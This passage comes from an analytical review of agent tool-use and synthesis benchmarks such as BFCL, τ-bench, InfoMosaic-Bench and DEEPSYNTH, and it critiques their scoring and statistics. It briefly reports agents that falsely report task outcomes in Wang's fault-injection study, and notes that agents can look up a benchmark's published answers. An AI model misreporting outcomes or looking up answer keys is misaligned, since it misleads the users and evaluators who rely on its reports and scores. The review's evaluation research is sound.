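But the grading made this loss almost inevitable. Of 869 steps that followed a mistake, the grader marked none correct. After a wrong call, the model's number differs from the one in the answer key, and the model can't work out the key's number because it can't see the functions' code. Even if it continued perfectly from its own number, it would fail every later step. The formula p^n therefore holds because of the grading rule, regardless of the model.

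Noorain and colleagues therefore regraded the same runs, giving credit for calls that correctly continued from the value the model held. A previous mistake now reduced the chance of a correct call by 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM, instead of 100%. Both estimates are uncertain (the interval for ALLaM runs from 7% to 50%), and only these two small models made enough mistakes to measure the effect. The arguments in these runs were only copied numbers. When the user's message supplies the arguments, as in many BFCL tests, later calls can still match the answer key after a mistake, so the effect should be weaker there.

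### Failed calls in successful runs

Models can also recover from mistakes, especially when a function returns an error. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, checked whether every call in a run was executable, meaning that it fitted the schema, used available values and met the function's conditions. They split the success rate into two parts:

success = q × s + (1 − q) × r

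Here q is the share of runs without a failed call, s is the success rate of those runs, and r is the success rate of the others.

GPT-5.4, following a plan that nobody had checked, succeeded in 94% of 200 BFCL conversations, although only 47% of the 200 had no failed call. Even if every conversation without a failed call succeeded, at least 89% of those with one (0.47/0.53) must have succeeded too.

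The 94% success rate is surprisingly high, since a quarter of the conversations came from the missing-parameter variant, and Liu and Han found that GPT-5.4 officially passed only about a third of the incomplete items. The two studies must have run or graded the conversations differently. The contrast between clean and successful runs is probably more reliable than the success rate.

Executable calls are not enough for success either. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark with simulated services and users, GPT-5.4 made only executable calls in 94% of runs when a second step checked its plan in advance. The highest success rate across the four set-ups was 69%, so at least a quarter of the runs with plan checking must have failed even though every call executed.

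### Lookups and writes

The formula treats all calls as equally important, but a redundant search usually does less harm than a wrong refund. Cuadron and colleagues measured the difference on the original τ-bench tasks. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer writes (calls that change the database) it had than a reference solution, did the same for lookups, and estimated how each mismatch affected the odds of success:

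| Model | Domain | Odds ratio per write mismatch | Odds ratio per lookup mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. An odds ratio is the number that each mismatch multiplies the odds by. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, one extra or missing write lowers an 80% chance of success to 14% (odds of 0.16), while one lookup mismatch lowers it to 76% (odds of 3.24).

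Much of this difference follows from τ-bench's database check, which by design ignores lookups and normally fails a run with an extra write. The regression also counts calls without checking their arguments, so an agent that sends its one refund to the wrong card has no mismatch, the same as an agent that gets everything right.

Cuadron and colleagues propose a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules before each write and asks the customer to confirm. Their results are somewhat better evidence that writes deserve special attention. With the safeguard, Qwen3-Thinking's score on the airline tasks of τ-bench Verified rose from 58.5% to 78.2%. GPT-5 gained only 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about a point on the corrected retail tasks. They didn't try the same checks on lookups, so we don't know how much of Qwen's gain depends on checking writes in particular.

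Writes made up only 14% to 18% of the steps in these runs, so a score that weights all calls equally mostly measures lookups. Imagine two agents on a task with eight lookups and two writes, where the agent can always repair a bad lookup but never a bad write:

| Agent | Correct lookups | Correct writes | All calls correct | Finished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 87.5% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
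| B | 97.5% | 60% | 90% | 36% |

Both agents have the same call-level score, but agent A finishes nearly three times as many tasks.

### A correct call with an unknown result

A model can make the right call and still not know what to do next. Suppose an agent books a flight and the airline's server accepts the booking, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout. It may book a second seat if it tries again, but it may have no booking at all if it doesn't. The timeout looks the same whether or not the booking went through, so the agent can't work out which happened through better reasoning alone.

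*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested how much the design of the functions matters in such cases. The experiments changed only what the interface offered and kept the task, model and injected fault the same. For instance, an interface can give each booking an identifier so that the server recognises a repeated request and doesn't book again.

The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. After a lost response, the better interface reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points. When a record or the agent's permissions had changed since it made its plan, unsafe changes fell by 50 points. Letting the agent check the final state reduced false reports about the outcome by 28 points on average. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success.

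Wang deliberately caused the fault in these tests, mostly on synthetic systems, so the results don't show how often such faults happen in practice. They do show that the same model can make equally valid calls but finish different numbers of tasks, depending on the software it calls.

### Requests modelled on real users

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three user habits, found in logs of real conversations, that earlier benchmarks mostly lacked. Users combine several small requests, leave out details they mentioned earlier, and switch between giving tasks, asking questions and chatting. The paper's benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four requests each. Language models wrote the conversations to imitate these habits, and people checked them and annotated the correct calls.

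None of the 57 models got all four requests right in more than 15% of the conversations. This sounds dramatic, but much of it is compounding:

| Model | Single requests correct | All four correct, predicted | All four correct, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 61.0% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.5% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

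The actual scores are slightly higher than the fourth power of the single-request scores, as we would expect if some conversations are easier than others. A model would need to get about 84% of single requests right to reach 50% on whole conversations.

The single-request scores show more clearly which requests are hard. Gemini 2.0 Thinking handled 95% of requests that needed no function, but only 52% of those where it should have asked for clarification and 40% of those that needed several calls. Its accuracy fell from 78% on the first request in a conversation to 50% on the fourth, probably because later requests depend more on earlier turns.

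WildToolBench compares the model's calls with the annotated ones, accepting any valid order, so its scores are still call-level. GPT-5 scored below the older GPT-4o and o1. It may handle casual requests worse, or it may have made reasonable calls that the annotators didn't list. A task-level score would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does a model's rank carry over?

A call-level score could still help in choosing a model if the models that call functions best also finish the most tasks, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compared average scores on the nine agent benchmarks of Princeton's HAL leaderboard with scores on other benchmarks. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

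| Compared with HAL's average | Models in common | Kendall's τ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL V4 | 7 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 0.84 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | −0.52 to 0.85 |

For BFCL, 0.43 means that the rankings agreed on 15 of the 21 pairs of models. Adjusting statistically for differences between benchmarks and between scaffolds raised agreement to 0.71 for BFCL and 0.87 for τ²-bench. With only six or seven models, even the adjusted figures are imprecise. They also compare each benchmark with HAL's average, rather than BFCL with τ²-bench, and BFCL V4's overall score isn't purely call-level.

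One general ability explains most of the differences between models on BFCL, so a model that does well on one kind of item usually does well on the others. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the results of 109 models on 1,000 BFCL items and found that a single dimension accounted for 81% of the variation.

This pattern may not hold among the best models. Sha and Zhao report that scores on two reasoning benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Similarly, BFCL may separate weak models from strong ones without showing which of two strong models to choose. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can do almost perfectly on BFCL's single-turn tests and still fail the multi-turn ones. GPT-5.2's BFCL scores come close to this.

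### When a call-level score is enough

A call-level score predicts task completion well when tasks are short, the model gets no chance to correct itself, and the last call returns the answer, as with simple database questions. A low score also predicts poor results on longer tasks, because a model that regularly picks the wrong function or invents arguments won't finish many of them.

A high score for correct calls is less informative than a low one. A company would learn more about a customer-service agent from how often its writes (calls that change data) are correct and from what it does after an error. A research agent makes almost no writes and can usually repeat a failed search easily. Its most serious mistakes may come after the last call, when it interprets the results.

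## InfoMosaic-Bench: questions built to need several sources

Most tasks in the benchmarks so far let an agent finish without weighing one source against another. Du and colleagues, who claimed that API benchmarks center on single tools, designed InfoMosaic-Bench to fill this gap. It has 621 questions in six domains, and 77 tools on seven MCP servers:

| Domain | Questions | Tools | What the tools cover |
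| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maps | 135 | 20 | Google Maps and AMap, a Chinese map service |
| Video | 100 | 11 | YouTube, plus Google's image and video search |
| Web | 100 | 2 | a search engine and a page reader |
| Finance | 100 | 29 | share prices, company accounts, currencies |
| Medicine and biology | 83 | 15 | research papers, clinical trials, genes, drugs |
| Multi-domain | 103 | all 77 | everything above |

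More than a third of the questions are in Chinese, including all the map questions. An agent can make up to 20 calls per question.

### Working backwards from the facts

Few people know enough about both medicine and finance to write questions that span them, and writing a good one can take dozens of lookups. Du and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write the questions in two stages.

In the first stage, one copy of the model (the synthesizer) writes a scenario based on a seed, such as an encyclopedia article or a clinical trial record. It then requests facts from another copy (the executor), which runs the tools and reports the results. The synthesizer specifies only a domain and the information it needs, which should keep it from building the question around the quirks of a particular tool. Once it has enough facts, it turns them into conditions that together identify one thing, such as a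 company, a trial or a place. The facts all concern one subject, so the conditions are related, unlike the randomly sampled APIs behind a ToolBench request.

In the second stage, a refiner splits the question into its conditions and passes them to a verifier that has only web search. If one condition gives the answer away, the refiner makes it vaguer or merges it with another. This repeats until no single condition leads to the answer and the verifier can't solve the whole question. Automatic checks then remove questions that took too few tool calls to write, that contradict themselves, or whose answers don't follow from the tool results. Finally, people review a sample and fix or discard bad questions.

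Splitting the work between the synthesizer and executor greatly increased tool use during question writing. Writing a question took an average of 59.1 calls to 43.1 different tools with the executor, compared with 7.8 calls to 5.6 tools without it. The 43.1 figure can't be an average over the whole benchmark, because that average would be only 26 even if every question had used every tool in its domain. It probably describes the multi-domain questions, since no single domain has more than 29 tools.

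### A company in a university city

One multi-domain question asks for the stock symbol of a company listed in the United States that meets four conditions. The paper gives the fact behind each condition but not the tool that supplied it, so the last column shows where an agent could look:

| Condition | Fact behind it | Possible source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters in a US city known for its many universities | Cambridge, Massachusetts | web search |
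| Minimal revenue early in the year, and a loss of slightly less than a dollar per share | first quarter of 2025: revenue of $4.658 million, loss of $0.92 per share | income statements |
| Share price more than doubled in mid-2025, with a six-month return of 80–100% by early August | $1.13 on 1 April, $2.51 on 31 July; six-month return of 92% | share price data |
| Develops treatments that edit DNA directly, for diseases caused by a single gene | CRISPR gene editing | web search or biomedical papers |

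The answer is EDIT, the symbol of Editas Medicine.

An agent would probably start with the city and the gene editing, since these are the easiest conditions to search for. They don't identify a single company, because Intellia Therapeutics and Beam Therapeutics also edit genes in Cambridge. The agent then has to look up each candidate's loss per share and share price, and eliminate the companies that don't match.

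This question requires the agent to combine more information than BFCL's question about the most expensive tea, because it has to check the same candidates against facts from several sources. But each fact only rules out candidates and no two sources disagree, so the agent doesn't have to reconcile anything. Only the symbol counts towards the main score, so an agent that picks one of the Cambridge companies without checking the accounts will sometimes be marked correct.

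### Several conditions, sometimes one source

Only 103 of the 621 questions are multi-domain, and some of the published examples need only one source. One asks for a clinical trial that tested how a drug affects the heart, and describes the trial's design, entry requirements, main measurement and location. All four appear in the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, so the hard part is finding the record. Another question describes a video by its upload month, its length, its channel's number of subscribers and the content of a popular comment. An agent may need three tools to check these details, but they are all on YouTube.

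Another example better fits the benchmark's stated aim. The task is to find a trial of a skin treatment with a study site north of Interstate 90 in Chicago. The registry gives the site's address and a map shows which side of the highway it is on, so the question requires both. Du and colleagues don't report how many questions are like this one and how many are like the heart trial question.

The filter also seems to have let some easy questions through. The preprint of October 2025 includes one that asks for the stock symbol of a European technology company that is headquartered in Espoo, Finland, made a loss in the first quarter of 2025 and has a beta (a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market) below 1. Many people would correctly guess Nokia from the headquarters alone. Du and colleagues printed this question under medicine and biology, presumably by mistake, and the conference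 version replaces it with the heart trial.

Vaguer conditions can also cause the opposite problem, because more than one company may fit them. The checks confirm that the answer follows from the tool results, but none of the steps described involves looking for a second answer that fits equally well, and an agent that gave one would be marked wrong.

### Two thirds of the parts, two fifths of the answers

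The benchmark reports two scores. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the agent's final answer is right. The pass rate is the share of sub-questions it gets right, which correspond roughly to the conditions in each question. In the Editas example, an agent could earn credit for identifying Cambridge even if it named the wrong company. GPT-4o judged both scores, according to Du and colleagues.

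A language model should be able to judge accuracy fairly easily, because the answer key is usually just a symbol, a trial number or a name. The pass rate is less certain, because the answer key for every sub-question in the map and video examples is blank, and the paper doesn't explain how the judge grades answers without a key. It also doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people.

The main test gave 14 models web search as their only tool. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (38.2%) and pass rate (67.5%). Du and colleagues conclude that agents often satisfy some of the conditions but fail to combine them all into a correct answer.

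The gap does show that GPT-5 often had part of the answer when it failed. Suppose that the pass rate is an average over questions, and that GPT-5 got every sub-question right whenever its final answer was right. Its pass rate on the questions it failed would then be

(67.5 − 38.2) / (100 − 38.2) = 47%

If it missed any sub-questions in its successful runs, the figure must be higher. The last column of this table gives the same minimum for other models:

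| Model | Accuracy | Pass rate | Minimum pass rate on failed questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% | 67.5% | 47% |
| o3 | 36.4% | 65.0% | 45% |
| Grok-4 | 25.4% | 39.4% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 24.2% | 61.7% | 49% |
| GLM-4.5 | 20.6% | 27.0% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 10.1% | 39.7% | 33% |

However, an agent can get half the sub-questions right without having found all the parts it needs to combine. An agent that answers the Editas question with Intellia has the right city and the right kind of treatment, so it should get two of the four sub-questions right. But it never found the right company's accounts, so it didn't have four correct facts to combine.

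Missing facts could explain the whole gap. If an agent had an independent 67.5% chance of finding each of four necessary facts, it would answer correctly only 21% of the time, even if it never made a mistake in combining them. GPT-5's accuracy is well above that, probably because its successes cluster on the easier questions and because it doesn't always need every fact. Measuring failed synthesis would require counting how often an agent got every sub-question right but the final answer wrong. The benchmark's labels should make this easy, but the paper doesn't report it.

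The pass rate may also depend on how much an agent writes. GLM-4.5 answered twice as many questions correctly as Kimi-K2 but had a much lower pass rate. Perhaps GLM-4.5 tends to give its final answer without listing the facts behind it, so the judge would have no facts to credit. This is worth checking before using the pass rate to compare models.

### Are the low scores built in?

Du and colleagues take GPT-5's score of 38.2% as evidence that web search alone is not enough. This reasoning is partly circular, because the filter was designed to remove questions that web search could solve. A low score with web search would be expected even if the web contained every necessary fact.

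It is more surprising that GPT-5 did as well as it did, because the verifier was also GPT-5 with web search and was supposed to have failed every remaining question. Some of the difference may be luck, since a model that fails a question once may solve it on another attempt. The verifier may also have searched less thoroughly than the agents did.

In the paper's test of the filter, accuracy was 45.1% on questions made without the rewriting stage and 31.3% on the full version. When GPT-5 rewrote the conditions without searching the web, accuracy was 41.7% (or 39.7%, according to the text of the paper). Du and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the questions now require true multi-source reasoning. But replacing "Cambridge, Massachusetts" with "a U.S. city renowned for its high density of universities" makes a question harder without adding a source, so the test doesn't show why the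 filter makes questions harder.

Using GPT-5 to write and filter the questions may also have affected the ranking. The filter removed questions GPT-5 could solve, which should lower its score compared with other models, but GPT-5 might interpret its own wording more easily. GPT-5 led o3 by only 1.8 points, or about 11 questions, so it isn't clear which is better.

### Domain tools instead of search

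If web search isn't enough, specialized tools should help. Du and colleagues reran GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 with the tools for each domain:

| Domain | GPT-5, web search | GPT-5, domain tools | Change for GPT-5 | Change for GLM-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maps | 32.59% | 40.00% | +7.41 | +5.93 |
| Video | 36.00% | 46.00% | +10.00 | +1.00 |
| Web | 29.00% | 32.00% | +3.00 | −4.00 |
| Medicine and biology | 53.10% | 43.37% | −9.73 | +7.23 |
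| Finance | 41.00% | 30.00% | −11.00 | −2.00 |
| Multi-domain | 41.75% | 39.81% | −1.94 | −1.94 |
| Overall | 38.18% | 38.61% | +0.43 | +0.90 |

(For finance, the paper prints a change of −9.00 for GPT-5, which doesn't match its own two scores.)

GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same with web search as with domain tools. The domain scores imply about 237 correct answers with web search and 239 with domain tools. Du and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by how they use tools, not by whether they have them.

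The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well, because in the single-domain runs the agents received the domain's tools *instead of* web search. GPT-5 could have scored lower in medicine and finance because it used the new tools badly or because it lacked web search. For example, the published finance question asks for a technology company in Austin, Texas, that made a profit in one quarter of 2025 and a loss in the next. The paper describes 28 of the 29 finance tools, and none of the descriptions mentions where a company is based or a way to search by city. An agent without web search would have to recall companies in Austin and check their accounts one by one.

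Only the multi-domain runs offered the domain tools alongside web search. Each model got two fewer of the 103 questions right, practically no change. This is better evidence that extra tools don't help these agents much, although it covers only a sixth of the benchmark. The comparison should also have favored domain tools, since the question writer used them to collect its facts and the filter worked against web search.

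The changes within each domain are uncertain too. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a change would have to reach about 11 to 15 points to be unlikely to be due to chance, and none does. The web questions also give an idea of the noise, since one model gained 3 points and the other lost 4 with nearly the same tools in both conditions. The gain in maps is the most convincing, because both models improved by a similar amount and a search engine rarely provides walking times. The loss in medicine is less convincing, because GPT-5 lost 10 points but GLM-4.5 gained 7.

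A better experiment would give each agent both web search and the domain's tools. If scores in medicine and finance still fell, the likely reason would be poor tool use.

### 22.4% of what?

According to the paper's abstract, 22.4% of failures come from using tools incorrectly or choosing the wrong ones, and the conference website's listing for Du and colleagues repeats this. The paper never shows how the figure was calculated, though it sounds like a share of failed questions. The paper's two breakdowns of what went wrong count different things.

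One breakdown sorts individual tool calls in the runs with domain tools into usage errors, selection errors, successful calls with unhelpful results, and successful calls with useful results. Du and colleagues describe these categories on their project page as results of tool calls. The wording of the 22.4% claim matches usage errors and selection errors, so the figure is most likely a share of calls.

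The other breakdown covers questions that GPT-5 failed when it had only web search:

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed information that was available | 167 | 39.6% |
| Guessed or made up details from too little evidence | 119 | 28.2% |
| Misunderstood the question | 41 | 9.7% |
| Used a tool incorrectly or misread its output | 39 | 9.2% |
| Ignored evidence against its first idea | 31 | 7.3% |
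| Found the right pieces but didn't link them properly | 25 | 5.9% |

Incorrect tool use accounts for 9.2% of failures in this breakdown, which has no category for choosing the wrong tool. The last three shares happen to add up to 22.4%, but two of them are unrelated to using or choosing tools.

The difference matters because a run can succeed despite a bad call, as the BFCL conversations showed. If 22.4% of calls were faulty, they could have caused agents to fail a much smaller or much larger share of questions.

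The second breakdown lists 422 failures, but an accuracy of 38.18% on 621 questions means only 384. The labels may come from a different run in which GPT-5 scored about 32%. The paper says that GPT-4o helped with the error analysis, but doesn't report whether people checked its labels.

### Most failures come before the final step

If the labels are roughly right, synthesis is probably not the main problem. In only 5.9% of the failures did the agent have the right pieces and not connect them. Adding the cases in which it ignored contrary evidence, which is also a failure to weigh sources, brings the share to about 13%. Du and colleagues conclude that most failures come from finding and selecting evidence rather than from reasoning at the end. This is hard to square with their explanation that the gap between accuracy and pass rate reflects a failure to integrate. The gap could instead arise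 because agents never find the right candidate and settle for one that meets half the conditions.

The largest category is hard to interpret, however. It covers agents that fail to extract information "already present in the tool or knowledge base", which could mean that an agent never searched for a record, or that it retrieved the record and overlooked the important line. The label doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the second is closer to a synthesis failure.

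The map questions provide a clearer picture, because Du and colleagues also recorded the stage at which each of those runs went wrong. There are 81 errors, exactly the number of map questions that GPT-5 failed with the map tools:

| Stage | What the agent does | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad search | collects possible places | 40 |
| Targeted lookup | gets details and distances for the candidates | 20 |
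| Evaluation | compares the last few candidates | 10 |
| Final check | confirms the choice | 11 |

In about half of the failures, the list of candidates never included the right place. One cause was poor keywords. For example, an agent looking for a landmark in Shaoxing, a city in eastern China, put the district, the type of place and a nearby street into one query and got no results. Only 10 of the 81 runs went wrong when the agent compared the remaining candidates.

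GLM-4.5's accuracy on finance, medical and video questions improved with more calls up to about eight, then leveled off and sometimes fell. Du and colleagues attribute this to redundant information. Harder questions may also have prompted more calls, which would produce the same pattern.

### People, and newer models

The conference version adds a comparison with people. Thirty-six engineering students worked on 60 of the questions, with three students attempting each one. They had up to 30 minutes per question and could use search engines and specialized websites, but not AI tools.

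| Domain | People | GPT-5 with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maps | 43% | 33% |
| Video | 37% | 28% |
| Medicine and biology | 30% | 48% |
| Finance | 20% | 48% |
| Web | 13% | 23% |
| Multi-domain | 6% | 45% |

The paper gives people an overall score of 27.8%, although their domain scores average about 25%. Either way, GPT-5 did better overall, at 37.7%. People did better on maps and video, but they could use map apps and YouTube directly, while GPT-5 could only search the web.

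The widest gap was on the multi-domain questions, where people got about 2 of 30 attempts right. They spent an average of 26 minutes on each, so many probably ran out of time. Specialists with a whole afternoon might do far better. Still, GPT-5's accuracy of about 40% on these questions does not show that it is worse than an educated person at combining sources.

The newest model tested on InfoMosaic-Bench is GPT-5, released in August 2025. The project page listed no newer models in February 2026, and no results from later models or independent audits of the questions seem to have appeared since. On MCP-Atlas, where GPT-5 also led at launch, the best score has since roughly doubled, partly because the rules became easier. Current models would probably do much better on InfoMosaic-Bench too, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

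New results would also be hard to compare with the old ones, because the tools return live data. One map question identifies a sightseeing tower in Dalian, China, partly by its drive time from the railway station, 12 minutes and 59 seconds. Traffic or a new road would change that time. The Austin question requires a company with a beta above 5, and data providers recalculate beta as share prices move. An agent that makes no mistakes in 2026 could still rule out the correct company because its beta has since fallen.

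## DEEPSYNTH and iAgentBench: telling failed search from failed synthesis

InfoMosaic-Bench's sub-question scores couldn't show whether an agent failed to find the facts or failed to combine them. Two benchmarks from early 2026 come closer to doing so. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEEPSYNTH, which has 120 tasks that people wrote by analysing real data. *iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) has questions that language models wrote about topics in the news, and it comes with the evidence behind each answer.

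### From a hypothesis to a task

Paul and colleagues started from data, whereas many benchmark writers pick a fact and hide it behind clues. Sixteen experts proposed 223 sources, such as official statistics, and wrote hypotheses that each source might support. One hypothesis was that air quality and deaths from pneumonia are related across regions of the UK. The experts then did the analysis and turned the results into questions. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the 120 questions on which both answers matched. This check should prevent many answer-key errors like those auditors found in τ-bench.

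Each task took about 5.5 hours to write and requires an agent to visit 4.2 web pages on average. As in the earlier benchmarks, some tasks need only one source. One task is to count the months in each year from 2001 to 2020 when net migration to New Zealand was negative, which an agent could do with a single table.

Another task does need several. It asks how accurately six polling companies predicted the 2021 Canadian federal election. The agent has to:

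1. Find the last poll that each company published before the election.
2. Find the actual vote shares.
3. Match up the categories: the six largest parties and "others".
4. Calculate each company's mean squared error.
5. Return the companies and their errors as JSON, a structured text format, from most to least accurate.

The error for one company is

MSE = (sum of the seven squared differences between poll and result) / 7

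so a poll that was 2 points off for two parties and exactly right for the rest would score (4 + 4)/7, or 1.1. If the agent uses a company's second-to-last poll by mistake, it gets the wrong error even if its arithmetic is perfect. The final answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

The six polls presumably disagree, but the agent doesn't have to decide which to believe, because the election result settles that.

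### Partial credit

Exact match, the strictest score, requires every company and every number to be right. F1 gives partial credit for each correct pair of a company and its number:

F1 = 2 × correct pairs / (pairs in the answer + pairs in the key)

An agent that gets five of the six companies right has an F1 of 10/12, or 83%, and an exact match of 0. If it also adds an unrequested seventh company, its F1 falls to 10/13, or 77%.

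Paul and colleagues also use an LLM judge, which is supposed to forgive differences in wording and small numerical errors. They illustrate the three scores with a question whose correct answer is India 4.5, China 7.8 and U.S. 10.5:

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India 3.6, China 8.7, U.S. 10.5 | 0 | 33.3 | 1 |
| India 3.6, China 8.7, United States 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
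| India 100.7, China 7.8, U.S. 100.6 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

F1 is too strict about names and scores a near miss the same as a wild guess. The judge seems too lenient, since it accepts 3.6, which is 20% below the correct 4.5. The paper describes the tolerance as 1% to 5.5%, but the judge's instructions give it in percentage *points*. Some DEEPSYNTH tasks ask for correlations, which lie between −1 and 1, so a margin of one point would accept a large share of all possible answers.

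### From 9 to 49

The highest F1 in the paper was 8.97, from OpenAI's o3-deep-research:

| System | Tools | F1 | Exact match | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-deep-research | yes | 8.97 | 2.5% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | no | 8.70 | 6.25% | 6.67 |
| Smolagents with GPT-5 | yes | 6.42 | 1.67% | 2.5 |
| OWL with GPT-4.1 | yes | 5.41 | 1.67% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 3.46 | 0% | 0 |

An exact match of 2.5% means three tasks out of 120. GPT-5.2-Pro's 6.25% would be seven and a half tasks, so that figure must have a different basis. The models without tools had to answer from memory, so their scores are weak evidence about either search or synthesis. The table also omits the newest model with tools, the combination most people would want to know about.

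In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran newer agents on DEEPSYNTH's 40 public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.2 in one agent program and 46.1 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.8 and 45.4, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.2 and 11.2. In the original paper, the best F1 on these tasks was GPT-5.2's 15.6. These seem to be the newest published scores, and models released since would probably do better.

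The comparison isn't exact, because scoring in the newer runs could fall back on a judge when F1 found no match. The answers to the 40 tasks are also public, since DeepSynth's leaderboard lets developers score their own results. Shi, Lin and colleagues warn that an agent with open internet access can sometimes look up a benchmark's published answers. Still, the threefold rise makes it hard to maintain that agents can barely do such tasks.

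The paper's recall figures for the public tasks (the share of the key's pairs that a system got right) are all multiples of 1/140, so the scoring probably pools the pairs from all 40 tasks. A task with 20 pairs, like the one on migration, would then count as much as 20 tasks with one pair each, which makes all the scores on the public tasks less stable.

### Planning, searching or combining?

Paul and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures in three ways. First, two people read 32 failed runs by OWL with GPT-4.1. They found navigation errors in 15 runs and synthesis errors in 16, where the agent had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion. A run could have more than one label, but the 32 runs had only 39 labels in total, so at most seven runs had both errors. At least nine runs therefore had a synthesis error and no navigation error. That is a larger share than the roughly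 13% of InfoMosaic-Bench failures that looked like synthesis problems, although the samples and definitions differ.

Second, the researchers gave the models the annotators' plan for each task, without the intermediate answers:

| System | F1 alone | F1 with the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.46 | 9.36 |
| Smolagents with GPT-4.1 | 3.75 | 10.50 |
| o3 | 3.29 | 12.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 10.40 |

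The project page concludes that agents lack effective planning, not reasoning ability. The gains show that planning matters, but even with the plan, Smolagents got only 10% of the tasks exactly right. It still had to find the data and combine it, and this test doesn't show which step failed.

The third test scored each intermediate step on 40 tasks. Three models scored between 3 and 12 on the first two steps and close to zero from the fourth step on. After a failed step, the next step also failed at least 91% of the time. Paul and colleagues interpret this as early search failures ruining everything after them. But nearly every step failed, so one failure would almost always follow another even if the steps were independent. The final answers scored between 17 and 20, higher than any intermediate step, which is odd if early mistakes ruin the rest.

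In this test, GPT-5.2, the only one of the three models with web access, often identified the right database and even the right download link, but its software couldn't open the Excel file or read a table that the page builds with JavaScript. These failures don't quite count as failed search, and they certainly aren't failed synthesis.

### Questions from the news

Dammu and colleagues wanted questions that people might ask, so they took topics from GDELT, a database that tracks news coverage. For each topic, their system collects web pages, has a language model extract the claims in them, and groups related claims into themes. It also records "connectors", claims that link one theme to another. A model then writes a question that should require at least two themes and a connector.

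Suppose a strike closes a port, and a carmaker in another country stops production because its parts are stuck at the port. The strike is one theme, the carmaker is another, and the delayed parts connect them. One possible question is why the carmaker stopped production.

Three language models must confirm that the evidence for each question supports a single best answer, and that the question becomes unanswerable or ambiguous if either theme or the connectors are missing. This tests whether a question needs several pieces of evidence more directly than earlier benchmarks did by counting tools or servers.

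However, the checkers receive only the extracted evidence. A single news article about the carmaker could easily mention both the missing parts and the strike. The question would then pass the check even though an agent could answer it from one page.

### With and without retrieval

Dammu and colleagues tested four models on 500 of the questions. Each model answered from memory, then with the first page of search results, then with a method called Reflexion, in which the model reviews its own answer and tries again:

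| Model | Memory only | With search results | With Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.6% | 63.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.2% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 53.2% | 62.8% |

Retrieval added between 6 and 18 points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it added 48 to 61 points, raising the same models' scores to between 66% and 74%. Dammu and colleagues conclude that models need both the evidence and the ability to integrate it.

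That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 35% of the questions when given the first page of search results, and some of those errors may have occurred because the results lacked the necessary evidence. Claude also answered well over half of the questions without any sources, so many of its correct answers may have come from memory rather than synthesis.

With search results, the scores are also close to those on HotpotQA, an older benchmark that Dammu and colleagues criticise for mostly rewarding models that follow a path from one snippet to the next. Mistral scored 65.4% on HotpotQA and Llama 53.7%. Reflexion raised Llama's score and lowered Mistral's, while the changes for Claude and Gemma are small enough to be due to chance.

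Researchers should be able to use the released evidence to check, for each wrong answer, whether the search results contained the supporting claims. If they did, the model failed at synthesis; otherwise, the search failed. The paper presents this distinction as one of the benchmark's main purposes but doesn't report how many errors were of each kind.

### Supplying the evidence

A cleaner way to isolate synthesis is to give the model everything it needs and see what it still gets wrong. Researchers often call this the oracle condition. It splits the failures in two:

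- lost to search = score with the evidence supplied − score with search
- lost afterwards = 100% − score with the evidence supplied

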